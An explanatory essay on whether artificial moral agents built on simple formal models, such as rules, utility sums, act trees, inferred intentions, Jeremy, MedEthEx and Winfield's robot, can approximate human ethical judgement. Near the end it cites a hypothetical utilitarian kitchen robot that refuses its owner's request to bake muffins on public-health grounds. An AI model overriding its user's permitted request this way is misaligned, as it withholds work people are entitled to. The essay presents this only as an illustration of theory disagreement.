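# Can artificial moral agents built on simple abstract models approximate human ethical judgement?

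## Artificial moral agents and what it means to approximate human judgement

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a program or robot designed to take moral considerations into account when it makes choices or judgements. Examples would be a care robot that weighs a patient's privacy against her safety before alerting her family, or a program that ranks patients for a scarce organ by some idea of fairness. Machine ethics, the field that studies and builds such systems, combines computer science with moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field and found 49 papers covering 48 systems that had been built, or at least described in enough detail to build.

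Research on artificial moral agents usually reduces ethical judgement to a model simple enough to write down: a set of rules, a sum of benefits and harms, a weighted list of features (each a described property of an option), or a small network that learns from examples. People also draw on reasoning, their feelings about the case, and past experience. Whether a simple model can approximate human judgement depends on which aspects of that judgement it has to match.

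Two terms can cause confusion. Some papers use "AMA" to mean an artificial moral advisor, a program that counsels a person who then decides. Tolmeijer and colleagues write "ethical machine" instead of "agent" because philosophers dispute what an agent is. The definition of an AMA as a machine with moral considerations in its design doesn't settle that dispute, or whether a machine could ever be a moral agent in the way a person is.

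### Moor's four kinds

The philosopher James Moor sorted ethical agents into four kinds in a 2006 article that machine ethics researchers still cite often. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) explains them for general readers.

- An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
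- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right sum, checks the balance first and often caps the daily withdrawal.
- An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. For this kind Moor had to turn to fiction, to the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act.
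- A full ethical agent can also judge a wide range of situations, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things) as well. Normal adult humans are the example.

Moor thought that machine ethics should aim for the third kind, explicit ethical agents. He considered full ethical agents too ambitious a target, at least for the time being, and implicit ones not ambitious enough. Explicit agents attracted him because they would act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. An implicit agent such as the cash machine gives out the right sum, but honesty plays no part in how it calculates that sum.

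The boundaries between Moor's four kinds of agent are not sharp. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines a moral agent, so it is debatable whether an autopilot, a standard example of the implicit kind, is an agent at all. They add that his categories do not separate machines by how they work technically. People still use the categories, and Czyszczoń (2025) asked whether they still serve regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

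The boundary between ordinary programs and artificial moral agents is not sharp, and simple models fall right on it. A cash machine applies a fixed rule to a few inputs (the balance, the sum requested, and the sum withdrawn that day). If the balance were replaced with a stranger's need and the daily cap with the weight of a promise, the same mechanism would give moral verdicts.

### One everyday case, reduced to a rule

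Ana has promised to drive a friend to the station. On the way to his house, she passes a stranger whose car has broken down in the rain. If she stops to help, her friend will miss his train. Should she break the promise?

A modeller might describe the case with four numbers:

- *n*, how badly the stranger needs help, from 0 to 10
- *q*, the chance that somebody else will stop soon, from 0 to 1
- *d*, how much the friend loses by missing the train, from 0 to 10
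- *b*, a standing charge for breaking any promise, which the modeller sets at 2

The rule is then to stop if *n*(1 − *q*) > *d* + *b*. Suppose *n* is 6, *q* is 0.5, and *d* and *b* are both 2. The left side is 3 and the right side is 4, so Ana should drive on. On an emptier road, with *q* at 0.1, the left side rises to 5.4 and she should stop. Economists would say this rule uses a utility function, which gives each option a number, with a higher number for the preferred option. Stopping gets *n*(1 − *q*), and driving on gets *d* + *b*.

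This is a simple abstract model, meaning a formal model that judges a case from a few predefined inputs by a fixed rule or a small set of fitted weights. It is simple because it uses only four numbers and one comparison. Instead of choosing *b*, the modeller could have asked a few hundred people about cases like Ana's and adjusted *b* until the rule agreed with them as often as possible. Fitting *b* this way would base the model on better information without making it more complex.

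The model is abstract because it leaves out the road, the rain and the two people, so it would give the same answer for a rescue at sea with the same four numbers. Someone also has to supply those numbers before the model can start, and looking at a stationary car and arriving at "6" is a large part of judging the case.

Quite a lot fell away in the reduction:

- The friend could release Ana from her promise if she rang him.
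- There are other options. She could call a breakdown service from the car, or take the stranger along.
- She and the friend have a history. Perhaps she let him down twice last month.
- The stranger's trouble has a cause, and Ana may be part of it, if it was her overtaking that put him in the ditch.
- Everyone involved has beliefs and intentions. The stranger may be faking. Ana may be glad of an excuse not to go.
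- Whatever she does, she may owe somebody something afterwards, such as an apology or a taxi fare.
- Nobody really knows *q*.

Models are meant to leave things out, and many omissions, such as the colour of the stranger's coat, do no harm. A designer could also easily restore several items on the list, for instance by setting *b* to zero whenever the friend has released her. But the list has no obvious end, and which item matters changes from case to case, so a designer who has added the items that mattered in earlier cases still does not know what the next case will require.

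### How a person judges the same case

Greene and Young (2020) describe moral thinking as the work of interlocking brain systems. The central ones represent the value of actions and outcomes. Other systems inform and adjust these, some by representing what other people have in mind and others by guiding thought with abstract knowledge, rules and goals. Ana, for example, might feel pity at the sight of a man standing in the rain before she has thought about anything. She might picture her friend on his doorstep looking at his watch, with a fair idea of how he will take it, and remember the woman who stopped when she herself broke down two winters ago. Then perhaps she argues with herself that a promise is a promise, but that he would do the same and there are other cars about. These parts affect one another. The memory strengthens her pity, and the thought about other cars may weaken it a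 little.

Dual-process theory groups such ingredients of moral judgement into fast, largely emotional responses and slower deliberation. According to Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, a person deliberates by consciously applying explicit principles, whereas emotional responses arise automatically, through processes the person cannot inspect. Joshua Greene, the Harvard psychologist associated with the theory, compares the moral brain to a camera with preset modes and a manual mode. In Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*, the manual mode is reasoning and the presets are emotional responses, which biology and social experience have shaped and which are quick but inflexible.

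Greene's own model adds a second claim, which readers often conflate with the first. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, describes the model as linking automatic processing to deontological judgements (those based on duties and rights) and controlled processing to utilitarian ones (those that favour the best overall outcome), and he rejects that link. Ana's case suggests why the two claims should be kept separate, since her quick response may well favour helping the stranger while her slow reasoning favours keeping the promise. The contrast between fast and slow is also in doubt. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene finds a critic's case against it compelling for the standard dilemmas and writes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision", though he still holds that distinct emotional and rational processes are at work.

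### Three standards for "approximate"

The claim that a model approximates human judgement can mean three things. *Verdict match* means that the model gives the same answers as people. *Process match* means that it reaches its answers by steps that correspond to the steps people take. *Responsiveness to reasons* means that it makes its judgements because of the considerations that bear on the case, and changes them when those considerations change.

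Verdict match is the easiest to measure, since it only takes a set of cases and a count of agreements. It is also the easiest to achieve without considering the details of a case. Suppose that most people would drive on in 90 out of 100 versions of Ana's case. A program that always prints "drive on" will agree with the majority 90 per cent of the time, but it will get wrong the ten cases in which the stranger's need should have changed the answer. An agreement rate therefore means little unless we know how a constant answer would score on the same cases.

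A trained model can fail in a less obvious way, by relying on a morally irrelevant detail. If whoever wrote the 100 cases happened to set all the urgent ones at night, a small network could reach near-perfect agreement by tracking the word "night". Its verdict on an urgent case would then flip if the case were moved to noon, although nothing that matters morally had changed. Testing the model on more cases by the same writer would not expose the fault. Changing one consideration at a time would, because it shows whether the verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

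Ana's formula does better than either of these, but it can respond only to changes in its inputs. Changing *q* can change the verdict, and for a good reason. But suppose the friend rings and releases her from the promise, though he would still lose just as much by missing the train. Stopping would no longer break her word, but the formula has no input for the phone call, so *b* stays at 2, the comparison is still 3 against 4, and the verdict is still to drive on. If *b* were zero, the comparison would be 3 against 2 and the verdict would be to stop. Even if nobody in Ana's position multiplies a need by a probability, the formula could agree with people in every case they were asked about, which would be a verdict match without a process match.

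A program can also have parts that correspond to those of human judgement and still give answers that few people would accept. For example, a programmer following dual-process theory might build one component that reacts quickly to distress and another that works through the consequences, but make the first far too strong. The resulting program would stop for every parked car.

Process match can even make an agent less responsive to reasons. If people stop less readily for a stranger whose looks they dislike, an agent that faithfully copies how they judge will do the same. Moor writes that the human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina was dangerously incompetent, and that a robot might distribute aid more competently and with less bias. Such a robot would be better because its decisions differed from people's.

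Moor also considered how to test an explicit ethical agent. One could compare its decisions with human ones or ask it to justify them, and he preferred asking for justifications because humans often disagree about ethics. This comes closer to testing whether the agent responds to reasons, but it is not enough, because a programmer could attach a persuasive stock paragraph to each possible output without the paragraph playing any part in producing the verdict. To find out whether a stated reason affected the verdict, one has to remove that reason and see whether the verdict changes.

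He was not strict about process. He argued that a chess program lacks consciousness but still plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well, and that ethics might be similar. The analogy is good for process but less helpful for verdicts. The rules of chess settle who won, so nobody needs to ask whether a program's moves resemble a grandmaster's. Ethics has no agreed way to settle which verdict is right, which is a large part of why researchers fall back on comparison with people.

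### An assessment from before today's language models

In a 2020 survey, Cervantes and colleagues reviewed models from the previous two decades and classified artificial moral agents (AMAs) by the strategies and criteria they use on ethical problems. They concluded that the technology had a long way to go before AMAs could replace human judgement in difficult, surprising or ambiguous moral situations.

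The three adjectives describe different weaknesses, and Ana's formula has all of them. A case is difficult when the two sides score 4 and 4.1, because the result then depends on guessed numbers. The friend's phone call is surprising because the designer didn't allow for it. The case becomes ambiguous if the man beside the car might be waiting for a tow truck and not want help, because then nobody can say what *n* is. A model could agree with people on a thousand ordinary cases and still go wrong on these. Moor raised a related problem a decade earlier. He called the lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, since computers worked best in well-defined domains.

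The survey's conclusion is based on a review of designs rather than a direct comparison of machines with people, and it was one of several positions on the subject. *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* (2021) lists an almost identical statement directly after the opposite claim, that machines will make better moral agents than humans because they are free of irrationality and emotional turmoil.

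The 2020 conclusion also predates today's large language models (LLMs), neural networks that are trained on text and can answer questions in ordinary language. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey, lists Cervantes and colleagues among the earlier overviews of the field. An LLM can take Ana's situation as a paragraph of plain English, including the rain, the history and the phone call, and nobody has to score the stranger's need as a 6 first. The conclusion is therefore best read as a judgement on models whose designers chose the inputs in advance.

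## Representing the facts, causes and intentions in a situation

Somebody had to look at a man beside a car and settle on a 6 before Ana's formula could compare two numbers. People do similar work whenever they judge, mostly without noticing. Before they ask whether an act was wrong, they have already worked out whom it affected, what caused what, and what the agent was trying to do. They can judge the same bodily movement differently if they describe it differently. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) imagine someone whose raised hand strikes a woman as she suddenly gets up from her chair. Observers may blame him more if he raised it to hit her than if he was eager to answer a question, although the blow is the same.

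Cognitive scientists have tried to state exactly how people turn a story into a description of its facts, causes and intentions. Much of this work uses sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several, because a small change to the story can alter the causes and intentions without changing the number of deaths.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, modelled his account of moral judgement on Noam Chomsky's account of language. English speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Chomsky explained this by rules that speakers know unconsciously. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) proposes that people know some moral rules in the same way. People first turn a story into a structured description of its acts, causes and intentions, then apply the rules to that description.

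Two versions of the trolley problem show why the structure matters. In the side-track version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns it on to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the loop-track version, the side track curves back to the main line, and the trolley would still reach the five if the man's body did not stop it. In both versions, throwing the switch kills one person and saves five, but Mikhail found that people judge it less permissible in the loop-track version. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) also set out to explain this finding in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*.

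To build Mikhail's description, an observer first puts the events in chronological order and links each to its cause, then marks the effects as good or bad. The observer adds intention last, because nobody can observe it directly. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the observer presumes that the bystander is aiming at the good effect and only tolerating the bad ones. The result is an "act tree" whose trunk runs from the bodily movement through the means to the goal, with the side effects as branches.

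| Event | Place in the side-track tree | Place in the loop-track tree |
|---|---|---|
| The bystander throws the switch | Act | Act |
| The trolley leaves the main track | Means | Means |
| The trolley hits the man | Side effect | Means |
| The man dies | Side effect | Side effect |
| The five survive | Goal | Goal |

Only the middle row differs. Mikhail argues that two legal rules can then explain a very large class of trolley judgements. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly deliberate harmful contact with another person. The other, the principle of double effect, can permit an otherwise forbidden act that has both good and bad effects if the agent does not aim at the bad effects and the good ones outweigh them. The principle can excuse the collision on the side track because it is a side effect, but on the loop the collision is how the bystander saves the five, which makes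 it intentional battery.

A programmer using these rules would need a definition of battery. *Any Animal Whatever* (Mikhail, 2013) offers one, partly with machine ethics in mind. Its three elements are a voluntary act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, and harmful contact as the result. A longer version adds that the victim did not consent and that the agent had no other legal justification, such as self-defence. A boxer's punch has the first three elements, but the opponent's consent distinguishes it from an attack in the street. It seems a program could check the three basic elements one at a time, but justification is harder to program because it covers an open-ended set of circumstances. American legal drafters shortened their definition of battery in 1965 by moving consent and justification into separate sections, but a court still has to consider them.

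Mikhail also uses the definition against Joshua Greene's account of emotion. Greene and his colleagues had compared brain activity during "personal" and "impersonal" dilemmas, and concluded that emotion drives the characteristic judgements about the personal ones. Mikhail sorted the same dilemmas into legal categories. Of the 25 personal dilemmas, he classed 22 as deliberate battery or homicide, two as rape or sexual battery, and one as a negligent failure to rescue. He classed only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas as batteries, and only one of those as deliberate. He argues that people first classify the act unconsciously, and then respond emotionally to that classification. His count shows that the two sets of dilemmas differed in more than emotional force. It can't establish whether the emotion or the classification came first, because strong feeling and a classification as battery would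 occur together on either account.

Mikhail describes the early evidence for an innate moral grammar as inconclusive but says that it gives the idea at least modest support. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail later tested the act trees more directly in six studies, reported in *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (2018). Their hypothesis did not predict some of the results, and they used three of the studies to look for explanations. They still argue that their method captures how people represent actions better than an alternative approach does, and they suggest uses that include robotics and artificial intelligence.

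Psychologists have also found that people's answers to trolley cases vary with the order in which they read the cases, the agent's distance from the victim and how the story describes the victim. An act tree does not represent reading order, so a program built on act trees would fail to match some human verdicts, although reading order gives no reason to judge a case differently.

Mikhail's theory describes what the mind has to compute but doesn't specify how the brain does it. A program with the right trees would draw the same distinctions as people, but possibly by a different process.

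### Inferring intention from a decision diagram

In Mikhail's tree, an effect is either a means or a side effect, but observers are often unsure what someone intended. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore treated intention as something an observer infers with more or less confidence, and they gave a mechanical test for it.

Their model starts from an influence diagram, a chart of a decision with three sorts of node. Decision nodes hold the agent's choices, state nodes hold facts such as which track the trolley takes, and utility nodes hold numbers for how good or bad an outcome is for the agent. Arrows show what depends on what. Solving the diagram means finding the choices with the highest expected utility. An outcome counts as intended if the agent foresaw it and if removing it from the diagram would change the best choice. (Strictly, the intention is the smallest set of foreseen outcomes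 with this property.)

On the side track, the survival of the five is worth 5 and the man's death is worth −1, so throwing the switch is worth 4. Removing the man's death from the diagram raises this to 5 and the agent still throws the switch, so his death is a side effect. Removing the survival of the five instead leaves only the −1 and the agent doesn't throw the switch, so saving them is intended. On the loop, removing the collision leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so the agent has no reason to throw the switch. Removing only the man's death doesn't change the agent's choice, because the collision still stops the trolley. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him, which agrees with the act tree.

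The test also covers plans with several steps. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a layout with one person on the main track and five on the side track, where a second switch further along can send the trolley on to an empty third track. Throwing the first switch looks seriously wrong on its own because it directs the trolley at the five, but throwing both switches saves everyone. The model attributes the whole plan to the agent.

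An observer usually doesn't know what the agent wants, though, or which norms he accepts. The model handles this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(intention, desires, norms | action) ∝ P(desires, norms) × P(intention | desires, norms) × P(action | intention)

The upright bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The program draws a possible set of desires and norms at random, works out what an agent with that set would do, and keeps the draw only if the result matches what the agent did. Suppose Hank turns a trolley away from one stranger and towards two. Hardly anyone with ordinary desires would do that, so agents who want somebody dead make up a large share of the draws the program keeps. If the one person is Hank's brother, a norm of putting loved ones first explains the same action without any desire for someone's death.

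The last step turns the inferred intention into a rating of how permissible the act was. With *h* for the probability that Hank intended harm and *d* for lives saved minus lives lost, the published settings give:

permissibility = 0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *h*))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3*d*))

The first term falls as harmful intent becomes more likely, and the second rises with the lives saved. If five people are saved and one is killed, *d* is 4. The result is then about 0.80 when *h* is 0.1 and about 0.24 when *h* is 0.6, although the same number of people live and die in both cases.

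Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Participants read trolley stories in which Hank threw a switch, with one, two or five strangers, or his brother, on each track, in eleven combinations. They answered yes or no to three questions: whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it to avoid killing those on the main track. In the brother cases, they also rated him on a scale from valuing all lives equally to valuing only loved ones. Participants judged the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer, and less permissible when the victim was the brother. In every combination, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track.

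The model's output correlated with the average answers at R = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A reduced version with three adjustable parameters instead of five still reached 0.95.

These figures are high for a small model, but they measure fit, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on new cases. A correlation with average judgements also does not show how often the model would agree with any one person. All eleven stories used the plain side-track layout, so they did not vary whether a man was hit as a means or as a side effect. The only evidence for the model on that distinction is that it matches the direction of the earlier loop-track finding. The researchers have no data from people for the two-switch layout and left that experiment to later work. The study is good evidence that people's verdicts follow their guesses about an agent's motives, but weaker evidence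 that people use anything like the removal test.

### Features that arrive ready-made

Many artificial moral agents start where these two accounts finish, with inputs that people have already chosen and filled in. If the only inputs are "number saved" and "number killed", the side track and the loop are the same case, and no choice of weights can make the model treat them differently. The second term of the permissibility formula, used alone and without its weight of 0.2, is one such model, and it gives 0.77 for both.

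The designer could add an input for whether the agent uses a person as a means. The model could then distinguish the two cases, but whoever entered the input would first have to trace the causes and work out the intention, which is much of the moral judgement. The same is true of a program that ranks patients by features such as age or expected years of life, where people disagree even about which features should count.

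The model in *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) judges agents in visual scenes. It combines an intuitive theory of physics with an intuitive theory of other minds to infer what caused the outcome and what was in the agent's mind. Sosa, Ullman and colleagues tested its quantitative predictions in three experiments. A model like this infers who caused the harm from the scene itself, but someone still has to choose scenes in which physical interaction is what matters.

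The trolley models also face the problem of choosing what matters. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues drew the diagrams themselves. Mikhail takes his test cases mainly from branches of law where lawyers long ago separated the material facts from the rest. Almost every sentence in a trolley story is relevant because the author chose what to include, but when Ana meets the stranger on the road, nobody has removed the irrelevant facts beforehand.

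A designer cannot rule out the irrelevant facts of that road one at a time, because facts matter in combination. Ana could ignore the colour of the stranger's coat until the radio reports that a man in a yellow coat has been robbing drivers who stop. Neither the coat nor the report would matter much to her without the other. Even 30 yes-or-no facts form 435 pairs, and the full set has more than a billion possible combinations of answers.

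AI researchers encountered a related difficulty, called the frame problem, when they tried to program robots to work out what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't change. Philosophers later broadened it into the question of how any thinker finds the relevant facts without first examining all the others. People somehow manage this, though imperfectly, partly by ignoring some facts.

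### Breadth, depth and the cost of leaving things out

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a way to measure how much such omissions worsen an agent's choices. It represents a moral situation as a network whose nodes are the people or other entities that matter and whose links show who directly affects whom. Breadth is the total number of nodes and links that an agent represents, and depth is the number of steps ahead for which it works out the consequences. The loss from limiting breadth or depth is "regret", the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the limited agent chooses, both calculated on the full network over unlimited time.

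The worked example is a social network with five accounts: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who is the only route between the two camps. Six links join the accounts, so the full breadth is 11. Each account has a polarisation score, which starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. A moderator can sanction any account. A sanction immediately cuts the account's polarisation to 0.2 and reduces its influence, but it also creates resentment, which feeds back into polarisation and fades slowly.

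At each moment the situation gets a negative score, made up of the average squared polarisation plus a tenth of the average squared difference across the links. Sanctioning the extremists alone leaves the connector at 0.6. The average squared polarisation is then (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36)/5 = 0.088, the differences add 0.017, and the score is −0.105. Sanctioning the connector as well brings it to −0.025. One moment later, resentment has pushed the scores to −0.213 and −0.070. Each later moment counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, so the totals so far are −0.297 for the narrow sanction and −0.088 for the wide one. The wide sanction looks clearly better. Kanwal and colleagues carried the calculation further:

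| Steps evaluated | No sanction | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

By ten steps the order has reversed, because the connector's resentment spreads through all of its links. A moderator who looks only two steps ahead misses this backlash, picks the wide sanction and incurs a regret of about 0.32.

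Too little breadth can cause the same loss. Suppose the moderator groups the extremists and the connector together as "troublemakers". The framework requires an agent to treat everyone in a group alike, so the moderator can't sanction the extremists alone, however far ahead it looks. The regret is again about 0.32. Three groups are enough to avoid this loss if the connector has its own group, and representing the five accounts separately would do no better here. The moderator needs to draw one particular distinction, and counting nodes and links does not reveal which one.

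An agent with limited resources must choose between representing more of a situation and looking further ahead. Suppose representing each node or link takes one unit of resources, and each step ahead takes one more unit per node or link. With 110 units, a moderator who represents all 11 nodes and links can look nine steps ahead. If the moderator must also represent a second network of the same size, there are 22 nodes and links, and the same 110 units allow only four steps. These figures cover following a single sequence of actions, and comparing many possible sequences can take far more.

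Kanwal and colleagues use the trade-off to reinterpret ethical theories as ways of allocating limited resources. Utilitarianism covers many people and adds up their welfare. Contractualism, which is concerned with the strongest objection any affected individual could raise, covers few people in great depth. Virtue ethics requires little looking ahead in the moment, because it relies on dispositions learned beforehand. They call these sketches caricatures. On this view, two people with the same values may disagree because one has considered more people and the other has followed the consequences further. On intentions, they cite research in which adults under mental load shifted from judging by intent towards judging by outcome, as young children do. If so, a model that ignores intention may agree better with tired or hurried people than with rested ones.

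*Bounded Morality* is a theoretical proposal and reports no experiment. The numbers in its moderation example are illustrative, and nobody compared the results with human judgements or with a real social network. The calculation of regret also assumes that the true network, the way it changes and the value of each outcome are known. That is reasonable for isolating the effect of limited computation, but it leaves out the problem of deciding which facts are relevant. To calculate Ana's regret for driving past the stranger, one would first need a complete list of the facts that mattered.

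## Reasoning from rules and consequences

Even with that list of facts, Ana still has to reach a verdict. Moral philosophers have spent centuries proposing ways to do this, some of them precise enough to program. Researchers call a system "top-down" if it applies a theory its designers chose beforehand, and "bottom-up" if it learns from examples of how people judge. About 70 per cent of the systems in *Computational Machine Ethics* that draw on rules or consequences are top-down.

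### Jeremy: adding up pleasure

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that lends itself most obviously to calculation. It holds that the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, that calculates this net pleasure.

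For each action and each person it affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2). The user also picks a likelihood: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products, and displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie. Ana's entries might look like this:

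| Action | Stranger | Friend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 × 0.8 | −1 × 0.8 | 0 |
| Drive on | −2 × 0.5 | 1 × 0.8 | −0.2 |

Ana should stop. On a busier road, where the stranger is "not very likely" to be left in the rain, the score for driving on rises to 0.4 and exceeds the score for stopping. Jeremy's recommendation therefore shifts in the right direction when other help is more likely. But Jeremy has no entry for the promise. If Ana had promised nothing and her friend had only hoped for a lift, the table would be the same. A utilitarian would reply that a broken promise matters only through its effects, such as the friend's distress, which the user can enter. But many people think a promise binds a little even when breaking it would upset nobody.

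The scale causes further problems. Jeremy has no separate entry for how long a pleasure lasts, which Bentham also counted, and its lowest score is −2, so a bad afternoon and a ruined life can score the same. A prank that would almost certainly be agony for one person and mildly amuse three onlookers scores −1.6 + 2.4 = 0.8, which is higher than the 0 for leaving everyone alone. A longer scale would fix this example, but with enough onlookers the prank would again score above 0.

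Anderson and colleagues considered utilitarianism consistent, complete and workable. They rejected it as a full account of ethics because it can permit killing one person to save five, which conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions. They still thought a machine might follow it better than a person can, because a machine calculates strictly and impartially and can consider every possible action. That is probably right, but it compares the machine with a person who is trying to apply utilitarianism, which a driver who stops out of pity is not doing.

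### MedEthEx: learning which duty gives way

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that several duties count in their own right, including keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. This suits Ana's case better than adding up pleasure does, but Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing by declaring the duty that supports it the most important. To prevent this, they collected cases on which ethicists agree and had a program find a rule that fits the answers.

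The program MedEthEx addresses one kind of medical dilemma. A health worker recommends a treatment, a competent adult patient refuses it, and she must either try again to change his mind or accept his decision. MedEthEx compares these two actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Strictly speaking, it is an artificial moral advisor rather than an agent, because the worker still decides.

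The scales for harm and good run from −2 to +2. Trying again scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. For a refusal to be fully autonomous, the patient must understand his situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

In one of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. It would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. On the published scales, the case comes out as follows:

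| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | −2 | +2 |
| Do good | −2 | +2 |
| Respect autonomy | +2 | −1 |
| Plain sum | −2 | +3 |

Anderson and colleagues hold that the worker should accept the patient's refusal, because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body, even though a plain sum favours trying again.

MedEthEx found its rule by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that covers every positive example and no negative one. The team supplied four cases with the ethicists' answers, plus four negative examples made by swapping the actions. Under the resulting rule, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean any preventable harm or a large loss of benefit. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit make 18 possible cases, and the rule learned from four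 of them also applies to the other 14.

A weighted sum could not have reproduced the rule's decisions on these scales. It would favour accepting the refusal in the antibiotic case only if autonomy weighed more than harm. Suppose another patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, and the patient faces some preventable harm but no loss of benefit. Accepting scores +1 on autonomy and −1 on harm, and trying again scores the reverse. The rule favours trying again, which would require harm to weigh more than autonomy, so no pair of weights fits both cases. A modeller could make the weighted sum work by scoring a fully autonomous refusal at +10, but that would build the rule into the scale.

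The learned rule also responds to some reasons. If the patient refuses the antibiotic because of an irrational fear of needles instead of religious conviction, his autonomy score drops to +1 and the verdict changes to trying again. A doctor could give the same explanation. But the verdict doesn't change if the infection is contagious and the patient shares a ward, because the harm scale covers only harm to the patient.

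MedEthEx provides only narrow evidence that a program's verdicts can match human ones. The correct answers came from the project's own ethicist and from the work of two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the team chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other applied fields. The Andersons later built GenEth, a more general program that does not start from a fixed set of duties. An ethicist enters cases, and the program adds features and duties as the cases require and revises its rule. A small group of ethicists given GenEth's dilemmas mostly chose the same answers as the program. This result also shows agreement only with experts, whose judgements may differ from those of patients or the public.

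### Winfield's robot: simulating what happens next

The user of Jeremy or MedEthEx has to predict the results of each action. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, wanted a robot that could predict them itself. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he argues that ethical behaviour requires an agent to represent itself and others and to anticipate the consequences of what they all do. He is interested in the scientific question of whether anyone can model moral behaviour computationally, and remains sceptical about using such agents in the real world.

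Winfield and two colleagues built the robot in 2014. According to *Computational Machine Ethics*, its "consequence engine" simulates the result of each action open to the robot. An evaluator then scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If all the actions leave a nearby human equally safe, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise, a separate layer of safety and ethical logic selects the action with the least dangerous result for the human. Suppose someone is walking towards a hole. If driving on scores 10 for him and crossing his path scores 2, the robot crosses his path.

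The trials used small wheeled robots, with other robots standing in for humans and a virtual hole as the danger. In the first set, the robot only had to steer safely past the hole. In the second, a "human" headed for the hole, and the robot moved to intercept it. In the third, two "humans" were in danger at once. The robot sometimes saved one of them, and occasionally both, but it often wavered between them until both had fallen in.

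The cause was that the robot repeated its simulations continually and chose afresh each time. When going to either human would leave the other at 10, the two options are almost equal, so a small change of position can switch the choice one way and then back. Each choice is defensible at the moment the robot makes it. A person running towards one of two drowning swimmers usually keeps going, because turning round wastes time. Comparing outcomes moment by moment does not make the robot keep to its first choice in this way, but a programmer could make it do so unless something important changes.

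Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used two humanoid robots, one of them playing a human, to test Asimov's three laws: protect humans, obey them, and preserve yourself, in that order of priority. The other robot followed the laws in simple scenarios, including some in which human safety conflicted with obedience. Van Dang and colleagues (2017) gave a home-service robot the same laws, but it scores each action from −5 to 5 on each law and adds up the scores. Unless the designer chooses the scores carefully, a +5 for obedience can outweigh a −4 for harm, which Asimov's order of priority rules out.

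### One agent, several theories

An agent built on a single ethical theory will disagree with everyone who holds another. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) illustrates this with a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for more chocolate muffins. Rautenbach and Keet suppose that an egoist robot, acting for its owner's satisfaction, would bake them, while a utilitarian robot would refuse because of the cost to public healthcare. They propose a standard file format for ethical theories, so that an agent can load the one its user holds. A theory in this format takes up a few kilobytes, whereas they estimate that storing every moral opinion of one person could take gigabytes.

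One paper applies four ethical theories to a train-control system that can divert a runaway train from five people towards one maintenance worker. Utilitarianism favours diverting the train because fewer people die. Egoism also favours it because the system acts for the train company, and five deaths would be worse for the company's business than one. Divine command theory, which the paper bases on the Ten Commandments, forbids killing the worker directly. The paper interprets Kantianism as forbidding it too, because diverting the train would treat the worker as a mere means.

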